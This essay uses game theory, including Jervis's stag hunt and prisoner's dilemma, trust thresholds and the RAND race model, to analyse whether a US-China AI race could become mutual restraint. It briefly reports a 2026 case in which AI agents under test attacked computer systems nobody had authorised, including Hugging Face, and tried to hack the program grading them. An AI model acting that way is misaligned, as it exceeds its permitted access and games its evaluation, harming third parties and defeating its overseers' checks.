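# How the Risk of Losing Control of AI Could Turn an Arms Race into a Stag Hunt

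## What is a security dilemma, and how does a stag hunt differ from a prisoner's dilemma?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and people disagree about whether either country could safely slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters in September 2026 that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller version of the argument in 2024. He wrote that once both governments understand what is at stake, the incentive to break out of an arms control deal, and the fear that the other side will do so first, make any such deal "extremely unstable". A philosophy teacher quotes and disputes that passage in the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s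 Dilemma*.

Others think that both countries would slow down if each trusted the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect their rival to race. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for one side only when it is confident enough that the other faces limits too. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could create that confidence without goodwill.

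The two camps are describing different games. In game theory, a game is a situation in which what each player gets depends on what the others choose. In the first camp's game, a country would race even if it knew that its rival had stopped, while in the second camp's game it would not. The political scientist Robert Jervis compared these two games in 1978 to work out when states can restrain themselves, and people debating AI still use his terms.

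### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to make them keep their promises, so each state has to look after its own safety. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. States have few ways to protect themselves that avoid this problem, but people within a country usually do. Someone afraid of burglars, for example, can bar the windows or move to a better neighborhood without threatening anyone else.

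One of Jervis's cases is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany started to build a powerful fleet, Britain objected that the fleet could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

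Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany's navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked that German colonies and trade were hostages to the Royal Navy in every quarrel, whether or not Britain meant them to be. This was still a security dilemma, which requires only that the same ships protect one side and endanger the other, not that two harmless countries misread each other.

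Katzke and Futerman see the same pattern in plans to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want America to race usually assume that the first country to build it could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. If that is right, an American project with purely defensive motives would still look to China and Russia like a threat to their existence. (Whether advanced AI would favor the attacker that strongly is open to dispute.)

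### Rousseau's stag hunt

Jervis takes the stag hunt from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters sets out to trap a stag. If they all cooperate, they catch it and everyone eats well. If one runs off after a rabbit, that hunter gets the rabbit, which is a worse meal than stag, and the rest get nothing.

Game theorists write C for cooperating and D for defecting, and put a player's own choice first. For AI, cooperating means holding back and defecting means racing. All the hunters rank the four outcomes in the same order, and Jervis gives each outcome its equivalent between states:

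1. CC: everyone stays and traps the stag (all disarm).
2. DC: one chases a rabbit while the others stay (one keeps its arms while the others disarm).
3. DD: everyone chases rabbits (an arms race, with a high risk of war).
4. CD: one stays while another chases a rabbit (one is disarmed while the others are armed).

This table shows the game for two states. A state's best outcome is 4 and its worst is 1, and the first number in each cell is for the state that chooses the row.

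| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose both states are holding back. A state that switched to racing would go from 4 to 3, so neither has a reason to switch. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which means that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Now suppose both are racing. A state that stopped on its own would fall from 2 to 1, so both keep going, and this is a Nash equilibrium too. Both states would prefer the first equilibrium, but neither can get there alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe how two countries can get stuck this way, with each losing if it changes course alone, although both would benefit from changing together.

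Jervis argues that a hunter who prefers stag may still chase a rabbit because he can't be sure what the others will do. One of them may not understand the situation, may lack self-control when a rabbit runs past, or may doubt someone else in the group. Voicing such doubts makes things worse, because hunters who hear them have more reason to expect a defection and so to defect first.

Something like this has already happened with AI. In September 2026, several American AI executives called for slower progress, while Johnson ruled out a moratorium. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese experts told the newspaper Global Times they saw little difference, because both positions served to contain China and preserve American technological dominance. Global Times is a state outlet, and the experts it chose may not represent Chinese opinion, but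 Jervis's hunters would react the same way.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think competition over AI looks more like this game than a race. Part of their "stag" is preventing mistakes that would hurt both countries, such as escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other, or reckless use of AI in a conflict.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by informing on the other. It differs from the stag hunt only in that the top two outcomes swap places, making the order DC, CC, DD, CD. A state still prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, but it would most like to race alone.

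| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

That swap removes the good equilibrium. If the rival holds back, racing raises a state's payoff from 3 to 4. If the rival races, racing raises it from 1 to 2. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a state that knew its rival would hold back would race to take advantage. In Jervis's terms, players in a prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive reasons to defect, while players in a stag hunt have only defensive ones.

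Jervis notes that defection is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma when the players meet just once. If they expect to keep playing with no known end, a state that cheats has to consider how the other will respond in later rounds, and Jervis analyzes the game much like a stag hunt. This matters for ordinary arms races, which go on for decades. It may matter less for AI if the first country to build a decisive system can prevent any further rounds.

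The same weapons can create either game, depending on which decision one looks at. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example with nuclear arms. In it, building a bomb lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has a bomb while its rival has none takes 2 from the rival. If neither builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gets 1 and its rival gets −2. If both build, they reach a standoff and each gets −1. The decision to build is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to fire is a stag hunt once both sides have bombs that would partly survive a first strike. If neither fires, each gets 0. If only one fires, it gets −2 because the victim retaliates, and the victim gets −5. If both fire, each gets −4. Neither side therefore wants to fire unless it thinks the other is about to.

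### What the two camps disagree about

In both tables the two lowest outcomes are the same, and a state would rather race alongside its rival (DD) than hold back alone (CD). Johnson's remark about losing the edge to China is about this preference, at least if one pictures America stopping while China carries on. The remark could be entirely true and the game could still be a stag hunt. A 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar comparison. It explains that states would race even at a high risk of catastrophe because the alternative is "guaranteed defeat", but defeat is only guaranteed if the rival keeps racing.

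The disagreement is over how to rank the top two outcomes, mutual restraint and racing alone. Aschenbrenner in effect argues that a government certain its rival had stopped would still want to build superintelligence first, because the decisive advantage is too great to pass up. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would not, because building superintelligence is so dangerous for the builder. They illustrate their view with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. These numbers are not estimates.

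Governments can easily leave mutual restraint out of the comparison. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compares Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concludes that Britain should build. Jervis thinks the analysis was strongly biased because it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

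Other orderings of the outcomes produce other games, three of which come up in discussions of AI. In Chicken (DC, CC, CD, DD), a mutual race is the worst outcome, so each side wants to race but would hold back if it were sure the other would race. In Deadlock (DC, DD, CC, CD), each side prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, as a government might if it thought the benefits of fast progress outweighed the dangers, so there is nothing to negotiate. In Harmony (CC, DC, CD, DD), each side does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

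### What states face that stag hunters do not

Jervis thinks a stag hunt between states is harder to manage than Rousseau's story suggests. Hunters have to worry only about what the others will do today, but a state also has to worry that a rival that is content now will become dissatisfied later, since new leaders come to power, values shift, and no government can bind its successors.

Countries seeking security may also have to expand. A country that depends on foreign supplies may try to control the places they come from, which is part of Jervis's explanation for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Expansion then gives them more to defend. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so there was a new sphere to guard to protect the gateways of India, which kept getting further away from India.

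The remaining difficulty is the security dilemma. States protect themselves with weapons that endanger others, so even a state that wants only to keep what it has may arm, alarm its neighbors and give them a reason to arm in turn. Rousseau's hunters can make each other lose the stag, but they have no means of protecting themselves that endangers the others.

### Racing, holding back and losing control

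In the debate over AI, racing means developing AI quickly, and holding back means restricting only the most dangerous development rather than giving up AI. Proposals differ in how much they would restrict. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train an AI system and restrict dangerous research, but people would keep the AI applications they already have.

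In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks for something milder. He wants developers to keep training new systems but to improve them more slowly, to allow time to make them safe and for outside evaluators to check. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Abraham and colleagues model an even milder choice. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk, and one of them always ends up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

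The kind of restraint being considered can change the game, much as deciding to build a bomb differs from deciding to fire one. A government might be unwilling to stop even if its rival stopped, but willing to slow down if its rival slowed down. Some of the disagreement over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma probably arises because people have different kinds of restraint in mind.

Restraint is meant above all to reduce the risk of losing control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. An incident in 2026 is a mild example of how this might begin. According to Amodei, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that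 the company detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests. People did stop the agents, so this was not a full loss of control.

An ordinary weapon is dangerous mainly to the other side, as German battleships were to Britain, but an AI system that its developers cannot stop is also dangerous to the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman point out that this danger is greater if, as the case for racing assumes, the system could defeat the armed forces of a great power, because the developer's own forces would have no better chance against it.

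## Which payoffs decide the game, and which decide how much trust it needs?

Some payoffs decide whether a state would hold back even if it trusted its rival completely, while others decide only how much trust it would need. A danger that falls on the country building an AI system could change either kind. In his 1978 article, Jervis lists the changes that make cooperation between states more likely: a higher payoff from mutual restraint (CC), a smaller loss from holding back alone (CD), a smaller gain from exploiting the other side (DC), a greater cost if cooperation breaks down (DD), and a stronger expectation on each side that the other will cooperate.

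### The cost of being exploited

Jervis thinks fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States can be calmer about it than people without a government could be, because people are easy to kill, while nations can survive a lot of damage. Adam Smith told a worried friend that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". That calm depends on being able to survive a loss. A hunter who will starve without a meal today will probably chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts the others.

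After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain had a much larger margin of safety than Austria. Britain was an island with stable politics. Small wars and border changes on the Continent did not affect its vital interests, foreign revolutions did not spread to it, and it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear and still stop it. Austria had strong powers around it and would be in grave danger by then. Revolutions abroad could also encourage groups inside Austria that wanted to overturn the existing order. The Austrian statesman Metternich therefore claimed a right to interfere in smaller states' affairs, and British leaders rejected that claim. Austria was easier to hurt and could protect itself only by threatening or harming others, so this account doesn't require it to have been greedier than Britain.

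When Americans debated whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how bad CD would be for the United States. Opponents of a crash program thought the country was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead on the hydrogen bomb. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build AI first is also partly about CD. Jervis says that the worst result of CD is the loss of sovereignty, and that states fear CD more when the other side's values and ideology differ greatly from their own.

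He does not think safety always helps. A state that is safe because it is much stronger than its neighbors can use that safety to exploit them, and they will arm in response. He thinks the best situation is one in which a state loses little if the other side cheats but suffers greatly in the long run if cooperation collapses.

### The other payoffs

A state that reacts quickly and severely to every increase in a rival's arms gives up the gains from cooperation and risks a needless arms race or war. The more it could lose this way, the more reason it has to wait for clear evidence of hostility. In the 1970s Ethiopia wanted a guarantee that the neighboring Territory of the Afars and the Issas, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that the railroad between them was already the best possible guarantee, because the territory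 could not do without the revenue.

However, Jervis does not expect trade to prevent war between large economies. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before they fought in the Second World War. Jervis gives more weight to fear of what war might do at home. After 1815, liberal statesmen feared that large armies would lead to despotism, conservatives feared that wars would lead to revolution, and Europe had an era of relative peace.

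The gain from exploiting a rival can be small for two reasons. A state may be unable to turn an advantage in arms into a political gain such as territory, or it may not much want the gain, because the land has few raw materials or would be expensive to garrison. Exploiting a rival can also hurt a state later. After 1871 Bismarck wanted the other powers to help him preserve the status quo, but they mistrusted him because of his earlier aggression. For AI, DC depends on whether a lead in the technology would give a country power over its rival, and on what else would happen to a country that used the lead.

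### Expecting the other side to cooperate

A state must also consider its rival's payoffs to estimate how likely the rival is to cooperate. It may even want to improve those payoffs. Around 1960, some American defense analysts argued that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less reason to fear being exploited. Inspection can also help, as can splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side sees how the other behaves before risking much.

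Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to understate what it would gain by exploiting its rival and exaggerate what it would gain from mutual restraint. But a government planning to exploit its rival would say the same things, so a government's statements about its own preferences are weak evidence of what they are.

Statesmen both overestimate and underestimate how hostile their rivals are. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a rival that objects out of fear proves its guilt. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when it treated Hitler as having limited grievances that a fairer international order could satisfy.

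### Temptation separates the two games

Jervis's payoffs do different work, as two subtractions show. If the rival holds back, a state that races gains DC minus CC. This is its temptation. If the rival races, a state that holds back loses DD minus CD compared with racing too. This is its exposure. As long as both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, the signs of these two quantities determine the game:

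| | Exposure positive (DD above CD) | Exposure negative (CD above DD) |
|---|---|---|
| **Temptation positive (DC above CC)** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Temptation negative (CC above DC)** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

Almost everyone in the AI debate agrees that holding back alone is worse than racing together, which puts the game in the left-hand column. Within that column, the sign of the temptation determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The temptation doesn't depend on CD, the payoff for holding back alone, so making that payoff better or worse cannot turn either game into the other.

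One of Jervis's own examples shows how easy it is to mix these up. A 1970s proposal would have guaranteed white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country, and Jervis explains why this might make more of them stay. He assumes that all of them were willing to stay if most of the others did. In a mass exodus, though, the last to leave would get the least for their property and have the most trouble finding a country to take them. With the guarantee, people would lose less by being last, so fewer would rush to be first. Jervis calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but the guarantee could work because people who will stay if the others stay are in a stag hunt.

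### The trust threshold

Oye (1985) writes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that when states play a game only once, only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size, at least in theory. That is correct for a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt, the best choice depends on what the rival will do, so a state that is unsure has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss, and the size of the payoffs matters too.

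Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The state's expected payoffs are:

- Holding back: *p* × CC + (1 − *p*) × CD
- Racing: *p* × DC + (1 − *p*) × DD

Holding back is better when *p* × (CC − DC) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (DD − CD). The left side is what the state gains by holding back if the rival does too, and the right side is what it loses if the rival races, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for *p* gives the lowest probability at which holding back is the better choice:

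**Trust threshold = (DD − CD) ÷ [(DD − CD) + (CC − DC)]**

In words, this is exposure divided by the sum of exposure and CC minus DC. Take the stag hunt from the earlier table, with CC at 4, DC at 3 and DD at 2, and treat the numbers as measuring how much better one outcome is than another. Now change only CD:

| CD | Exposure | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 67% |
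| −7 | 9 | 90% |
| −97 | 99 | 99% |

Every row is a stag hunt, in which the state's favorite outcome is mutual restraint. Yet in the last row, a state that was 98% sure its rival would hold back would still race. An observer who saw two such states racing could easily mistake their situation for a prisoner's dilemma. But better assurances could stop this race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

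The sign of the temptation decides which game the states are playing, and within a stag hunt its size helps set the threshold. If CD stays at 1 but DC rises from 3 to 3.9, the threshold rises from 50% to 91%. A state that only slightly prefers mutual restraint to racing alone needs to be very sure that its rival will hold back, even if it would lose little by holding back alone.

Game theorists call holding back risk-dominant when the threshold is below one half. A state that had no idea what its rival would do, and so gave each choice a 50% chance, would then hold back. Above one half, racing is risk-dominant, although mutual restraint is still better for both. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, the payoffs are 10, 2, 1 and 0, which put the threshold at one ninth, or about 11%, so holding back is risk-dominant. That result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. If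 that payoff were −8, the threshold would be 53% and racing would be risk-dominant. Experiments are needed to show whether people actually choose the risk-dominant option.

A government can be cautious because its threshold for cooperating is high or because it thinks its rival is unlikely to cooperate. Jervis's account of France between the world wars includes both reasons. Just after the First World War, France was willing to give up more than Britain for security, which amounts to a higher threshold. It also saw Germany as more of a threat throughout the period, which lowered its estimate that Germany would cooperate. Reassurance from Germany could have raised that estimate, but France would also have needed less reassurance if it had felt less vulnerable.

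Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive the same condition by starting from mistrust. In their model, each state might be a "bad" type that always acts aggressively, while a normal state has stag hunt preferences. Restraint is possible only if each side thinks the other is likely enough to be normal. If everyone knows the first state is normal but the first state doubts the second, the first will race to protect itself, and the second, expecting this, will race too. Even when both sides have enough trust, a mutual race remains an equilibrium, so restraint is possible but not guaranteed.

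### Waiting to see what the rival does

This is consistent with Jervis's claim that fear of CD, holding back while the other side races, drives the dilemma most strongly. In a stag hunt the only reason to race is defensive, and if the loss from CD is large enough, a state can have reason to race even when it is almost certain the other will hold back. CD can therefore be the main cause of a race without affecting which game the states are playing.

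He also gives CD a role that the threshold formula leaves out. When holding back alone does a state little harm, it can wait to see what its rival does before choosing and still respond in time, so it doesn't need to race at the first ambiguous sign of danger.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze a game of this kind, in which one state moves first and the other sees the move, perhaps imperfectly, before answering. If the second state sees the move correctly, it races whenever the first state does, so the first state can never race alone. The first state can therefore ignore DC and weigh a chance of CC and a risk of CD against a certain DD. Its threshold becomes (DD − CD) ÷ (CC − CD), which falls from one half to one third in the example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

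Moving in turn also removes the mutual race as an equilibrium if the first state's trust is above its threshold. The first state can hold back knowing a normal rival that sees this will hold back too, so the two don't end up racing merely because each expects the other to.

These benefits depend on the second state reading the first state's move correctly. In the same example, taking turns lowers the threshold only if the chance of mistaking restraint for racing is below one third. If CD is −7 instead of 1, so that a state loses more by showing restraint while the other races, that chance has to be below one eleventh.

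The model also assumes that the second state can always respond in time. Jervis's resilient state could do that, and so could Britain after Napoleon. If a few months' delay in developing AI would put a country permanently behind, it could not risk waiting, and the two countries would in effect be choosing at the same time again.

### How a costlier race can produce Chicken

Exposure is DD minus CD, so a worse mutual race lowers both exposure and the trust threshold. But Jervis warns that if DD becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into Chicken, in which each side tries to make the other back down.

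If DD falls from 2 to 0 in a prisoner's dilemma where DC is 4, CC is 3 and CD is 1, a state does better by holding back when its rival is certain to race, since 1 is more than 0. But it would still race if the rival held back, since 4 is more than 3. The game has two equilibria in which the states make definite choices, and in each of them one state races and the other holds back. Each state wants to be the one that races, so each tries to convince the other that it will not stop. Jervis's list of tactics includes making commitments, cutting off or manipulating communication, and pretending not to understand.

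In this game, the more a state trusts its rival to hold back, the more reason it has to race. With these numbers, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back, and hold back if it thinks the chance is lower. In a stag hunt, assurances of restraint could end the race, but here they would invite the other side to exploit them.

A stag hunt becomes Harmony, not Chicken, when the payoff from a mutual race falls far enough. Suppose a state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone and 1 if only its rival races. Lowering the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 0 then makes holding back better whatever the rival does. Jervis's warning therefore applies to states that would still prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. Frightening two governments with the consequences of a mutual AI race could help a great deal if neither wanted to race alone, but if both did,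 each might keep racing in the hope that the other would back down.

A state can have similar leverage when its partners gain a lot from cooperation. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, got his way in the Common Market by threatening to break it up, because his partners valued it too much to let it fail. A state that badly needs an agreement on AI might likewise have to make concessions to get its rival's consent.

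### Where do the preferences come from?

The analysis so far has taken the payoffs as given. In *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, Jervis (1988) criticizes this approach, which his own article had helped to start, for not asking how common prisoner's dilemmas really are or how states form and sometimes change their preferences. The objection has some force for AI, because giving mutual restraint a 4 and racing alone a 3 assumes that states prefer mutual restraint, which is what the two camps disagree about.

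Nuclear strategy may be an example of the damage this can do. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, argues that the economist Thomas Schelling began by assuming that both superpowers wanted peaceful coexistence, then modeled their standoff as a prisoner's dilemma because the stakes were so high and each side's intentions so uncertain. High stakes and uncertainty suggest that a state needs a lot of trust, but they are poor evidence that it wants to exploit its rival. Amadae believes that the choice of model made it seem normal for a state seeking security to want dominance, and helped prepare the way for President Carter's 1980 directive on fighting and winning a prolonged nuclear war. The link to Carter is open to dispute, since Amadae reports that Brian Auten credits what Carter's advisers learned about the balance of power. Schelling's influence also wasn't limited to the prisoner's dilemma.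 Acemoglu and Wolitzky list "Schelling's dilemma" as another name for the problem they model as a stag hunt.

One reply to Jervis's criticism is that Oye had already treated payoffs as having causes of their own, including military technology, economic conditions, ideology and domestic politics. Another is that a model can show what follows from a set of preferences while other research finds out where they came from. Oye also passes on a warning against assuming a tragic misunderstanding whenever states clash. An analyst should first consider Deadlock, in which the two sides have no shared interest in restraint. Two countries racing to build AI might be in Deadlock, in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt with too little trust, and the race would look much the same from outside.

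Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, replies that Jervis conflates preferences over outcomes with preferences over actions. Game theorists take preferences over outcomes as given and derive preferences over actions from them. The difference hardly matters in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a state with that game's preferences over outcomes will always race. In a stag hunt, a government can switch from racing to holding back because it now thinks its rival is more likely to hold back, even if its preferences over outcomes haven't changed.

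Powell adds that the distinction has limits, because an outcome in one game may be a choice in a larger one. In the bomb example from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, "both countries have bombs" is the outcome of the decision to build and the starting point for the decision to fire. "Racing alone" is also followed by further events, so its value to a government depends on what the government expects to happen after building the system, including whether it could still control the system.

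## Which of these payoffs does the risk of losing control change?

The risk of losing control lowers three of the four payoffs and leaves the fourth, mutual restraint (CC), roughly unchanged. Racing alone (DC) and racing each other (DD) are both worth less because a racer may lose control of what it builds. Holding back alone (CD) is also worth less, because an AI system that escaped its developers would not stay inside the rival's borders.

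Two of these changes are on Jervis's list of things that make cooperation more likely: a smaller gain from exploiting the other side and greater harm if cooperation breaks down. The third makes cooperation less likely, because the risk increases the loss from holding back alone, while Jervis's list calls for a smaller loss.

All this assumes that racing makes loss of control more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to think so. A race would leave less time for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It would also draw money and people away from safety research, make the two countries less able to cooperate on it, and encourage secrecy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes racing as trading some safety for a competitive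 advantage. If both states hold back, they avoid this extra danger, but it would return if one signed an agreement and kept racing in secret.

### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues at the American research organization RAND built a model that makes these effects easy to calculate. Two countries each choose once whether to race, without seeing the other's choice, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose *c*.

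| Outcome | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both hold back (CC) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* |
| Races alone (DC) | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| Both race (DD) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |
| Holds back alone (CD) | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |

If the rival holds back, a country that races raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Coming first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, so the head start is worth *G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Racing also brings the cost *c*, so the temptation is *G* − *c*. When *G* is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which with these payoffs is a stag hunt.

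### Why the fear of being left behind remains

The two payoffs that make up the exposure, DD and CD, both include −*c*, so it cancels out and leaves *G*:

**Temptation = *G* − *c***

**Exposure = *G***

If the rival is racing, the danger exists whether or not the state races, so the danger gives it no reason to stop, and stopping would still make it more likely to come second. Abraham and colleagues point out that in all their games a country will want to race if it expects its rival to race, but they don't spell out that *c* has no effect on how strong this motive is.

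The trust threshold is then *G* ÷ (*G* + *c* − *G*), which simplifies to *G*/*c*. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, then *G* is 2. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (CC) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races alone (DC) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Both race (DD) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Holds back alone (CD) | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
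| Temptation | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Exposure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trust threshold | none | none | 67% | 40% |

With no shared loss, the countries compete only over who comes first, and they gain nothing by both slowing down. A shared loss of 1 gives them a reason to want mutual restraint, but each would still do better by racing alone, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a loss of 3 they are in a stag hunt, and with a loss of 5 they need less trust in each other to hold back.

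Exposure is 2 in every column, so the threshold falls only because racing against a rival that is holding back becomes a worse mistake. The threshold never reaches zero. Even if *c* were 20, a state that thought its rival more than 90% likely to race should race too.

This is why pointing to the danger doesn't easily answer the argument that "if we don't build it, then they will", which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out to rebut. The argument implies that we will be exposed to the danger whether or not we build it. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. The problem is worse in the RAND model, because officials who are certain that the rival will race cannot reduce the risk by stopping, so they accept no extra danger by racing.

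Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation and draws a bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, two states watch the value of AGI change and decide when to deploy it. The first to deploy pays an investment cost. If its AGI is safe, it takes most or all of the value, and if not, both states suffer the same catastrophe. A state's expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether it or its rival deploys first, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. States therefore deploy even when they expect a loss, in what Tan calls the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because deployment produces an expected loss in more cases, yet neither state waits any longer to deploy.

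Tan attributes the difference from the RAND result to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, while Tan's states are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. Tan therefore compares DD with CD and leaves out CC, as the British memorandum on the Seistan railway did. But inside the suicide region, deploying has a negative payoff, so a state that was sure its rival would never deploy would not deploy either, which makes the game a stag hunt between states that no longer trust each other.

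Tan's result still depends on the probability of a catastrophe, even though the size of the catastrophe cancels out. If the winner takes everything, states begin to deploy when the value of the prize reaches the investment cost divided by the probability that the AGI is safe. Lowering that probability from 90% to 10% makes the required value nine times as high, because a state that loses control of its AGI doesn't collect the prize.

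The RAND model leaves out this effect because the winner always receives *A* in full, and *c* is subtracted afterwards. Suppose instead that a race has a 20% chance of ending in a loss of control that leaves nobody with *A* or *B*. Exposure then falls by 20%, from 2 to 1.6. At a 50% chance it would still be 1. So a government has somewhat less reason to fear being left behind if it thinks the winner will probably lose control, but not if it only thinks that losing control would be worse.

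### When the race lasts many rounds

Countries can change speed over time, so in a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which happens with probability *p*, the countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and play again. This return is *r*(CC) when both hold back, *r*(DC) for a country that races alone, and so on.

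On average there are *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds before AGI arrives, which is nine if *p* is 0.9. If each country has to pick one speed and keep it, mutual restraint is stable when

***G* − *c* < [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*r*(CC) − *r*(DC)]**

The interim returns can either support the stag hunt or undo it. If a lone racer earned 0.2 more per round than it would under mutual restraint, nine rounds would add 1.8 to the temptation. With *c* at 3, that would raise the temptation from −1 to 0.8, and the game would no longer be a stag hunt.

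Countries can also react to each other. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both hold back until one of them races, and after that both race for good. A country thinking of cheating has to compare one round of racing alone with everything it loses in the permanent race that follows. Rearranging the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive, restraint is stable when

***c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*r*(CC) − *r*(DD)] > (1 − *p*)*G* + *p*[*r*(DC) − *r*(DD)]**

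The left side is the cost of a permanent race compared with permanent restraint, and the right side is the benefit of cheating for one round before the race starts. If the interim returns are all equal, the condition reduces to *c* > (1 − *p*)*G*. With *p* at 0.9 and *G* at 2, *c* only has to exceed 0.2. Two countries with *c* at 1, which would certainly race if they chose once, can therefore hold back as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

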